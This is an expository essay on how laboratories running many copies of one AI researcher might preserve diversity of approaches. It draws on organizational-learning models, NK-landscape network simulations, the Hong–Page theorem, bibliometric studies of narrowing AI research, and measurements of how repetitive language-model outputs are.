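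Experiments don't remove the risk of premature convergence either. March argues that the rewards of exploration are less certain than those of exploitation and take longer to arrive, while practice keeps improving the results of the familiar method. A copy working on a new approach may get poor results at first, see a higher score on the leaderboard and switch. Jo's formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. If a good approach has a 10% chance per period of showing its value, a copy with a 10% chance per period of switching preserves it for the group 53% of the time, compared with 11% for a copy with a 90% chance of switching. Experiments help if they show the value of good approaches sooner, but not if the copies have already dropped them. A laboratory could also slow the switching by limiting which copies see one another's results.

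March's model assumes that the organization always knows which members know more than the code, even though nobody in it can observe reality. This assumption is too optimistic for automated research. Rodan tried using length of service to identify these members instead. When this was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing, even in an unchanging world. A laboratory comes close to meeting March's assumption only if it has a reliable test score.

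March makes a second argument about coordination, which doesn't depend on where beliefs come from. Suppose that each organization's performance is a random draw from a bell curve and only the best performer wins. Against one rival, a higher average always helps. As the number of rivals grows, a wider spread matters more, and with enough rivals it can outweigh a lower average. March expects close coordination to raise the average but narrow the spread, so several independent projects may be more likely to come first than one coordinated project. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory searching for one excellent method, if its copies' separate projects really differ.

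## Who should see whose results: models and experiments on groups solving problems

In March's model, members learn from one another only through a single shared code, whereas automated researchers can read one another's results directly, and the laboratory decides which results each copy sees. Scholars who study this kind of choice describe a group as a network, in which two members are linked if each can see the other's current solution and its score. A network is efficient if news reaches everybody in a few steps. Some teams of automated researchers already use a forum that every copy can read, which is the most efficient network possible. A discovery spreads slowly in an inefficient network, such as a ring in which each member sees only a few neighbours.

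As in March's model, a group that shares everything at once may agree too early. How likely this is depends on the problem.

### A small landscape with two peaks

Most of the models use an artificial problem called an NK landscape, which comes from work by Kauffman and Levin (1987) on evolution in genetic networks. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. The solution's score is the average of the N contributions.

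Suppose that N = 3 and K = 2, and that the solution is a recipe for training a model. The three choices are whether to filter the data, whether to use a larger model and whether to train for longer. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 means filtered data and a larger model without longer training. If its contributions are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, it scores 0.9. Adding longer training changes all three contributions, because each choice depends on both of the others, and they might fall to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The eight recipes could have these scores:

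| Recipe | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A hill climber changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. A climber who starts at 000 can improve only by moving to 001, which scores 0.6. Changing any one choice from there lowers the score, so 001 is a local peak, a solution better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. The best recipe, 110, differs from it in all three choices. A climber who starts from a random recipe and tries changes in random order ends at 110 half the time and at 001 the other half.

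If K is 0, each choice has one best setting whatever the others are, so a climber always reaches the top. As K rises, the landscape gets more local peaks. Twenty choices give about a million solutions, too many for a group to try them all.

Now suppose that three climbers start at 001, 010 and 100. If they see one another's scores and copy the best, the second and third switch to 001 immediately, and the whole group stays at 0.6 for good. If they work alone, the second and third each have a 50% chance of reaching 110, so the chance that at least one of them does is 75%. The others can then copy that solution when they compare results afterwards, which brings the whole group to 0.9.

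### Better early, worse late

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated groups like this on larger landscapes. Members looked at their neighbours' solutions from time to time, copied the best one if it beat their own, and otherwise kept exploring. Well-connected groups did better early, but in the long run a fully connected group did worse than one in which each member saw only the nearest neighbours. Copying more often, like adding links, sped up early progress but worsened the final result.

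The scoring makes a local peak look especially bad. Lazer and Friedman divided each score by the highest possible one and raised the result to the eighth power, so that most solutions were mediocre and only a few were very good. On that scale, the local peak in the example would fall from two-thirds of the best recipe's score to only 4% of it. This makes sense for a laboratory looking for one exceptional method. If a decent method would be nearly as useful, the loss from settling early is much smaller than in the simulation.

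An experiment with people gave the opposite result. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil in a 15-round online game. Across 256 experiments, groups that shared information did better on average than people working independently, and efficient networks did better than inefficient ones. Mason and Watts had designed the maps to favour exploration, which should have helped the inefficient networks.

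They attribute the difference to how people decide when to explore. Simulated members copy whenever copying benefits them, but people choose more strategically. Mason (2011), describing what appears to be the same game, reports a social dilemma in which each player earned more by exploiting what others had found, but the group did better if its members explored.

The experiment provides less evidence about a forum for copies than it first seems to. Every player saw the results of just three of the 15 others, and the efficient and inefficient networks differed only in how the players were linked. The experiment therefore supports short paths between members, but it doesn't show whether everyone should see everything.

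Earlier work with people also suggests that no single network is best. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with local cliques did better on some problems but not on others. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed, so even people with different backgrounds produce less varied solutions when they can see one another's scores.

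### How members copy one another

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They simulated 100 agents on NK landscapes, with two rules for copying. Under both rules, an agent looks at the solutions of three randomly chosen contacts. It considers the highest-scoring one under the best-member rule and the most common one under the conformity rule. It adopts that solution only if it scores higher than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent tries changing one choice in its own solution, as it also does under the conformity rule when all three contacts have different solutions.

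Barkoczi and Galesic compared ten networks on a landscape with N = 15 and K = 7 (they define K slightly differently) and ran each combination 1,000 times for 200 steps. Inefficient networks did better under the best-member rule, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but efficient networks did better under the conformity rule. The correlation between final performance and the network's diameter (the longest distance between any two members) was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under the conformity rule.

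The best-member rule raised scores fastest at first, but it soon drove the whole group to a single solution, usually a local peak. Conformity was slower but reached higher final scores in every network. Suppose 10% of the group has a promising new solution and all the other members' solutions differ from one another. An agent that looks at three contacts has a 27% chance of seeing the new solution at least once, which is all the best-member rule requires. The conformity rule requires seeing it at least twice, which has only a 2.8% chance. Once half of the group has the solution, the chances are 88% and 50%. Conformity therefore gives the group time to explore before a solution spreads.

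A fast rule then works best in a slow network and a slow rule in a fast one, as Barkoczi explains in *What Makes Groups Successful?* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development). This could account for Mason and Watts's result, because their players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had. Barkoczi and Galesic don't know exactly which rules the players followed, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

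A leaderboard that every copy reads combines the best-member rule with a fully connected network. On complex problems, groups with that kind of pairing ended with the lowest performance in these simulations. But on a simple landscape with one peak, groups using any of the rules eventually found it, and those using the best-member rule found it first. A leaderboard may therefore suit a laboratory tuning a well-understood method better than one looking for a new method.

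The simulations also suggest that a laboratory could make a simple change and show each copy a few randomly chosen results instead of the full ranking. Agents that looked at three contacts did better on complex landscapes than agents that looked at nine, whichever rule they used, because a small sample often misses the current favourite. The laboratory shouldn't hide everything, since agents that never looked at anyone else's solution did worse in the end than those that copied the most common solution in a small sample.

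Copying the most common solution is riskier for copies of one model. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents start at random points among 32,768 possible solutions, so at first hardly any two agree and nearly all of them explore. Copies of one model may agree from the start. If 70% of them have the same first idea, a copy that looks at three others has a 78% chance of finding at least two with that idea. The copy would still reject that idea if its own scored higher, but the group would lose the slow, exploratory start that makes conformity work.

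### Subgroups and delayed sharing

A laboratory can also slow the spread of results by dividing its copies into teams. Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2025) report in *Conformity* that Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) found that semi-isolated subgroups give the best balance between high-performing solutions and synchrony, meaning similarity across the organization. Members of a semi-isolated subgroup communicate mostly with one another but keep some links to the outside.

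The NK model suggests why dividing a group into loosely linked teams could work. Suppose that a fully connected team of five ends on the best peak 40% of the time. If four such teams work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds the best peak is 87%. Complete isolation would leave the other teams on worse peaks, but a few links are enough to pass on the winning solution. One fully connected team of twenty would probably also beat 40%, since it has more starting points, but early copying would waste many of them. The 87% figure assumes that the four teams fail independently. If the teams are copies of one model and all start from the same idea, they are likely to end on the same peak, so dividing them would gain nothing.

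Waiting before sharing results can have a similar benefit. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) concerns scientists who abandon a good theory too early. Transient diversity means a community pursues several approaches for a while before it agrees on one.

Suppose a new method is better than the old one, but any single test of it has a 30% chance of suggesting otherwise. If one copy runs a test and nine others act on the result, all ten abandon the method 30% of the time. If all ten test it before reading one another's results, the chance that most of the tests are misleading is about 5%. This requires nine extra tests, and if every copy sets up the test in the same wrong way, ten tests are hardly better than one.

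*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of dense networks. In its model, members can copy each other or collaborate by combining their perspectives to reach solutions they could not otherwise reach. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of people working independently. Highly connected networks did better when collaboration dominated, while inefficient networks did better when copying dominated.

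The best arrangement in that model was to collaborate first and copy later. Collaboration raised the group's best score, and copying raised the average. Over ten rounds, one round of collaboration before copying was enough for the fully connected network to beat a line of members on both measures. *Copy or collaborate?* points out that a fully connected group then needs only one round of copying to bring everyone up to the level of its best member. Copies of one AI that read one another's notes easily should be very good at this last step, but they may gain less from collaboration, which depends on members having different perspectives to combine.

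### Why a second copy of the best solver may add nothing

A well-known theorem addresses how much a different perspective is worth. Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random from a large, diverse population can beat a team of the best individual performers. In their models, random groups of 10, 20 and 40 did better on average than equally large groups of the best performers, according to the University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*.

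The earlier recipes show how this can happen. The hill climber changes one choice at a time. A second kind of researcher, the reverser, can only reverse all three choices at once. Both keep a change only if the score rises. Starting from a random recipe, a climber alone averages 0.75 and a reverser alone averages 0.625, so the climber is the better researcher.

Two climbers who take turns improving the same recipe still average 0.75, because they get stuck in the same place. A climber and a reverser always reach 0.9, because whenever the climber stops at 001, the reverser turns it into 110. A team that works in turns stops only where every member is stuck, so a new member helps only if it can improve a recipe that the others can't, which a copy of an existing member can never do.

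This reasoning leads to a simple version of the theorem, which needs the following conditions:

- No kind of solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, some kind of solver in the population can improve it.
- One kind of solver does best alone, and the pool is large enough to contain many of that kind.

A team of top performers then consists entirely of one kind, and it stops wherever that kind stops. A random team that is large enough includes every kind, so it never gets stuck before the best solution. But if the reverser makes up 5% of the population, a random team of 20 has only a 64% chance of including one, and a team of 40 has an 87% chance. Hong and Page likewise rely on the idea that the best performers in a large pool tend to be alike.

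Thompson, a mathematician, argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's work is fundamentally flawed. She considers their theorem trivial once its errors are corrected, and unrelated to the computer experiment they present beside it. The charge of triviality is easy to understand from the simple version. Its conditions already guarantee that somebody can help wherever the best solver is stuck, and a large pool fills the top team with solvers who can't help one another, so there is little left to prove. The theorem also doesn't establish that real teams of experts are nearly this similar.

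Kuehn (2017) replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn does value her discussion of how much the result depends on choosing the team at random. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) rebuilt the computer models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but find that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

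The criticism weakens the theorem as advice about hiring people, because the best people in a field are never identical. Copies of one model come much closer to being identical, so the part of the theorem that looks artificial for humans describes them fairly well. However, the theorem doesn't imply that a laboratory should replace its best model with a random mix of weaker ones. Adding a reverser would bring no benefit if it could not improve on 001. Page makes a similar point about his own research in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. He says a person's expected contribution depends on the context, because it lies in improving the group's decision.

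Copies can do better than two climbers sharing one recipe if they start from different recipes. If two climbers start from separate random recipes and compare results at the end, there is a 75% chance that at least one reaches 110, and their best score averages 0.825. With four climbers, the average is 0.88, close to what one climber and one reverser achieve. If all four start at 000, they all end at 0.6. Assigning different starting points can therefore replace much of the missing diversity, and it costs far less than building a second model. It works only if some starting point leads the model to the best solution, and for some problems there may be none.

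### Scientists who all consult one AI

Human scientists could lose variety in a similar way if they all take advice from the same AI. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues model this in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), using 100 simulated scientists on an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. Each scientist starts at a random solution, which represents a set of beliefs, tools and research practices. In each round, a scientist has a 25% chance of consulting colleagues and otherwise tries changing one choice. A few scientists have far more connections than the rest.

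The AI can advise on only four of the twenty choices. A personalized AI tries all 16 combinations of those four and suggests the one that works best with the rest of that scientist's solution. A non-personalized AI suggests the combination used by a successful scientist, whether or not it suits the person asking. A scientist adopts the suggestion only if it improves the score, but asking uses up the round.

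O'Brien and colleagues study two uses of the AI. As an "Oracle", it replaces some consultation with colleagues, for example when a scientist asks it to summarize the literature. As a "Quant", it replaces some of the scientist's own exploration, for example when it analyzes a complex dataset. The table compares four communities: one without AI, one with each kind of AI, and a mixed one in which half the scientists have the personalized AI. The share of rounds follows from the model's probabilities.

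| What the AI replaces | Chance of asking the AI instead | Share of a user's rounds spent on the AI | Best community in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting colleagues | 25% | 6% | Personalized |
| Consulting colleagues | 75% | 19% | Mixed |
| Own exploration | 25% | 19% | Personalized, just ahead of mixed |
| Own exploration | 75% | 56% | Mixed |

As an Oracle, the non-personalized AI helped at first but later left the community with a mediocre solution. To see why, O'Brien and colleagues measured the share of choices on which two scientists differ, which averages 50% at the start. This share fell faster with the non-personalized AI than without any AI, and faster still when scientists asked the AI more often. The AI drew its suggestions from the ten best performers, so it made everyone's solutions more like theirs.

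As a Quant, the non-personalized AI always produced the worst community, partly for a different reason. The choices interact, so four settings that work well in one solution may work badly in another. As a result, scientists rejected most of its suggestions later in the simulation, and each rejection wasted a round. Even the personalized AI could add little once it had optimized its four choices. Scientists who asked it in 75% of the rounds they would otherwise have spent exploring had fewer than one round in five left for exploring, and their community did worse in the end than the one without AI.

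The mixed community avoided this because its members without AI kept exploring, while the others made large early gains that everyone could copy. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with Wu (2023), in which a community did best when some members copied their best neighbour and others copied any neighbour doing better than themselves. On a much more rugged landscape (K = 10), asking the personalized AI more often helped, probably because a scientist there learns less from trying nearby solutions. Relying heavily on an AI may therefore do less harm in fields where small changes to a known method rarely improve it.

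This AI has no prior of its own. It either passes on what some scientist has already found or searches its four choices exhaustively, so the loss of variety comes entirely from how advice spreads. A real language model also favours some ideas over others, and would suggest the same ones to everyone who asked. The simulated scientists start in different places, but a laboratory whose researchers are all copies of one model has to create those differences itself.

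## How narrow human AI research already is

Human researchers also crowd into a few approaches, so a laboratory can't tell how much diversity it would lose by running copies instead of employing people until it knows how varied human research is. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured that variety over the years in which deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large datasets) became dominant in the field.

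Klinger and colleagues started with the 1.84 million articles that scientists had posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review. About 89,000 were in four categories devoted to AI. To find AI papers filed elsewhere, such as medical applications, they looked for articles that used unusually many of the terms typical of those four categories. Of the AI papers, 94% dated from after 2012 and 60% from after 2018.

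A topic model then sorted the papers by subject. This is a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts and estimates how much of each abstract belongs to each group. It produced 750 topics, and Klinger and colleagues removed 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret. They measured the diversity of the rest in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly the papers spread over the topics. One version is Shannon entropy, the same formula as idea entropy but with topics in place of approach families.
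- Weitzman diversity adds up the distances between topics, where two topics are far apart if they seldom occur in the same paper. It ignores how many papers each topic has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.

Suppose a field has two topics that are 0.8 apart. If each has half the papers, Rao-Stirling diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, Rao-Stirling diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, while Weitzman diversity stays the same.

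Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with another topic model, a different definition of AI papers and an equal number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end. "Narrowing" is therefore a slightly strong word for this trend, although diversity stopped rising while the number of papers was still growing fast.

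### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with at least one company-employed author and 1,000 with none. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware that deep learning needs. Universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

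The difference is less clear between individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published, and estimated the effect of being a company in eighteen ways. Only five of the estimates are more than two standard errors from zero, though in all five companies are narrower. The narrowest organizations included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so being large and prestigious may matter as much as being a company. Papers involving companies received about twice as many citations on average (26.5 against 13.6), which could draw other researchers towards the same topics.

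Diversity inside organizations seems to have risen slightly, if at all, while diversity across the field stalled. One can rise without the other. If one organization works only on vision and another only on language, each has an entropy of 0, but together they have 1 bit. If both then divide their work equally between vision and language, each rises to 1 bit and the combined entropy stays at 1 bit. Similarly, each copy in a team might try several approaches while the team as a whole covers few, because the copies all try the same ones.

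### What later data show

In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 AI conference and journal papers published through 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are equally large and approaches 1 when one topic has almost all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they suggest it rose because deep learning was overshadowing other topics.

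Zhou and colleagues say this is consistent with Klinger and colleagues' result, but the timing differs. Between 2012 and 2017, concentration rises in one analysis while diversity rises in the other. One possible reason is that more kinds of AI researchers began posting on arXiv in those years, which would have made its collection of papers more varied even if the field itself was not diversifying. In both analyses, the field was no longer broadening by the late 2010s.

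More recent data cover computer science as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the technical terms in random pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at a nearly constant rate, starting well before ChatGPT and slowing slightly since 2021. Physics and mathematics hardly changed. Most of the apparent rapid convergence in biomedical papers disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about licensing and authors' contributions.

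They attribute the trend in computer science to growing interest in deep learning and generative AI. That growth can make computer science papers more alike on average even if AI research itself hasn't become narrower. If AI grows from 20% to 50% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 25%.

AI research is most clearly concentrated in work on language. According to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), over 60% of papers at three leading conferences on language processing were about large language models by 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts roughly 445 papers on these models at one of the conferences, ACL, in 2025, while topics tied to particular tasks stagnated. But new subtopics were multiplying within research on large language models, such as models that look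 up documents before answering.

How narrow the research looks depends on how finely one divides the topics, as with approach families. Suppose that 60% of papers are about language models and the other 40% are spread evenly over twenty other topics. If language models count as one topic, the entropy is 2.7 bits, equivalent to about 6.5 equally popular topics. If they count as twelve equal topics instead, the entropy rises to 4.85 bits, equivalent to about 29 equally popular topics.

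### Scientists who adopt AI tools

Other sciences offer a different comparison because their researchers increasingly use the same set of tools. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

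The study trained a language model called BERT to recognize AI use from titles and abstracts, starting with papers from AI journals and conferences. Experts labelled a sample by hand, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. Most of the period studied came before chatbots, so "AI" here mainly means methods for analyzing data, such as neural networks that classify images. The model misses any AI use that the title and abstract don't reveal.

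Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this gap probably reflects which scientists adopt AI. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who adopted AI in their third year with others who had similar records up to then but never adopted it. By their tenth year, the adopters received only 24% more citations and published only about 10% more papers. Matching on early records can't rule out other differences between the groups.

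To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, then measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This distance is sensitive to outliers, but the AI papers also had lower entropy, another measure of spread.

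Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. However, the 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a decline over time. Only 0.75% of papers use AI, so the direct effect on all of science must be small. Papers that share any method may also be more alike than papers in general, so it would help to know whether papers using another popular technique show a similar gap.

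The same study found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that share a non-AI source. Some pairs that didn't cite each other were extremely similar, which suggests that researchers were unknowingly doing overlapping work. Copies of an AI researcher that share a memory could avoid much of this duplication by checking what the others are doing.

Data seems to be the main cause of the concentration. Scientists used AI more in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 in the early machine-learning period to 0.43 in the period of large models. A topic's funding and earlier citations had almost no relation to AI use.

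If so, a tool that supplies missing data could broaden research. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, seems to have done this. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The AI's capability may matter too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI draws scientists towards well-understood areas and only highly capable AI makes them pursue more novel work.

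### Why people crowd together, and whether copies would

Klinger and colleagues review several causes of narrowing in AI research, including hardware. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and fast graphics chips originally made for video games. Success then attracted money for more data, software and computers that suited deep learning. Copies inherit this bias because they run their experiments on the same machines. If one method takes an hour to test and another takes ten, 100 hours of computing is enough for 100 trials of the first but only ten of the second. Copies might reduce the bias a little by writing good software for neglected methods, which few people have time to do.

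Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods, add to the pressure. A researcher who needs a record score has reason to improve the leading method, since a new one may take years to catch up. Copies would probably make this worse. A laboratory can't have people judge the work of thousands of copies, so it will prefer problems that can be scored automatically, and every copy will then try to raise the same score. AI use in other sciences has similarly concentrated where data are plentiful.

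Hiring narrows the field because companies recruit from, and collaborate with, the same leading universities. Running copies takes this much further, since every copy has had exactly the same training. That training includes the literature that Klinger and colleagues measured, so a model may learn to favour whatever was popular in it. Background information in the prompt can still vary the results. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one model's suggestions for 24 different researchers fell into 22 distinct groups.

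Copies are most likely to escape the narrowing caused by careers and citations. Suppose a researcher who tries an unpopular method publishes two fewer papers but has a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 papers to the field. If the researcher would get credit for only 20 of those, the expected reward is one paper, so it makes sense to stay with the popular method, even though the field would gain an expected five papers for the two lost. A laboratory that could benefit from 60 of the 100 would expect to gain three, so it should assign a copy to the method, since the copy has no career to protect. But laboratories also compete, and one that needs results before its rivals may still put all its copies on the leading approach.

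Career incentives also discourage people from publishing failures. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that losing null findings (results that show no effect) substantially reduces net knowledge. Copies could record every failed experiment with little effort, so the others would not need to repeat it. However, one badly run experiment might then lead all of them to reject a good idea.

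### Topics across a field, methods within a project

None of these figures gives a direct baseline for a team of copies. Klinger and colleagues measured topic diversity, the range of subjects and techniques in all of a field's papers. A team working on one problem needs method diversity, the range of ways its members try to solve it. Either kind of diversity can be high while the other is low. For example, if 100 teams apply the same method to 100 different problems, topic diversity is high but there is no method diversity within each project.

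The rise in diversity after 2012 may be an example of one family of methods spreading while the measured range of topics grew. Klinger and colleagues link the rise to researchers using deep learning in a growing variety of settings. A fair comparison would give the same problem to equally large groups of people and AI copies, and count the families of approaches each group tries.

A field may also narrow because it has found something that works. Continuing to divide effort equally between deep learning and much weaker methods would have wasted a lot of work. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes the flat or falling number of papers on machine translation as a sign that the subject is maturing. Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may only reflect inertia, or academics who lack the skills or equipment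 for the best current methods. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between how broad a subfield was and how often its papers were cited or how much they disrupted earlier work. They take this as evidence that breadth does no harm, but the finding is weak evidence both for that and for the claim that breadth helps.

Deep learning is the best argument for continuing to work on unpopular methods, since it depended on mathematics that for decades seemed to have little practical use. A large human field can sustain such work even when it is quite concentrated. If 1% of 10,000 researchers work on an unfashionable method, that is 100 people, some of whom may stay with it for their whole careers. If nine copies of an AI researcher choose independently and each has a 1% chance of picking that method, there is only about a 9% chance that any of them will try it.

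## Asking one model for many research ideas

Whether any copy tries an unfashionable method depends on how varied the model's ideas are when a laboratory asks for many of them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an early study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model generate thousands of ideas, few of which were distinct. As Xu and colleagues summarize the study, judges could still find the model's ideas novel, though less feasible. These results are compatible because someone who judges one idea at a time can't tell that the model would generate it repeatedly.

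Models have improved a great deal since then, but newer ones still repeat themselves. Researchers disagree about how much, mostly because they disagree about how to measure it.

### How alike two answers are

Most of these studies turn each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model, the kind of program that Hao and colleagues used to map scientific papers. If a and b are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

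cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, with each model answering each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto word for word.

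Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. They took responses from 43 of the original models and compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

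Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The version they quote says the answers form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Another version says only that two regions stand out in a two-dimensional plot, and adds that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The rest used many rarer metaphors.

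A laboratory is better off with a model that has one dominant idea and many rare ones than with a model that has only two ideas, because running more copies will eventually produce the rare ones. But it may take a lot of copies. Many of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several options, and in a newer sample of 15 models, a river appeared in 85% of the answers that gave a single metaphor. Other requests may produce more variety, since time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics in that sample.

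Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) makes a rough comparison by counting exact matches rather than using embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times each. When asked for a tree, models said "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of people gave it as their first response. Over the 20 categories with human data, the top answer averaged 69% for models and 36% for people. However, the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were asked to list as many examples as they could, not just one. Naming a member of a category is also very different from designing an experiment.

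Those figures pool many models, but the variety among copies depends on how much a single model's answers vary. Most models name cheddar as their favourite cheese. Claude Fable 5 named gouda, but it did so in all eight runs, so copies of it would be no more varied on this question than copies that all name cheddar. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in only seven.

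### Ten hypotheses from one model or from ten

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a test much closer to research. Twelve models from four providers read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed new hypotheses to extend each one. Each model answered ten times per paper. On the materials papers, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for answers from different providers. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

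The test also used the Vendi score, which converts similarities into an effective number of distinct ideas. For n ideas, the calculation has three steps:

1. Make a table of the similarity between every two ideas, with 1 wherever an idea meets itself.
2. Divide every entry by n and find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. They describe how the ideas spread over independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can serve as shares.
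3. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The last step in calculating the Vendi score converts an entropy into a number of ideas, as 2 to the power H does for approach families. Ten identical ideas score 1, and ten ideas with no similarity score 10. Unlike idea entropy, the Vendi score doesn't require a list of families.

Ten hypotheses from ten different models scored higher than ten from one model. The score rose by about a quarter on the materials papers, from 2.9 to 3.6, and by about a fifth on the biology papers, from 2.6 to 3.1.

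A model can score 2.9 with more than three distinct hypotheses. If every pair among ten ideas has similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 9s)/10 and the other nine are each (1 − s)/10. The Vendi score is then 3.1 for s = 0.72 and 3.8 for s = 0.64. Both are close to the reported values for materials, so the Vendi score here adds little information beyond the average similarity. Ten different ideas with a similarity of 0.7, the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for everyday requests, would score only 3.2.

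Hypotheses about the same paper may have a different baseline, which the test didn't measure, so the low scores alone are weak evidence that the hypotheses were the same. The comparison between one model and ten is more useful. It suggests that changing provider adds some variety but not much.

### Where training removes variety

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference optimization adjusts it towards answers that raters like. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* blames preference optimization, because raters tend to reward what is familiar. Its experiment didn't compare models before and after that stage, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

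Parikh compared training stages using three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the average entropy of the answers fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.09 at the end of training. This is equivalent to a fall from about nine equally common answers per category to 2.5, and then to 2.1. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in all three models, although part of that drop reflects the base model learning to answer the question at all.

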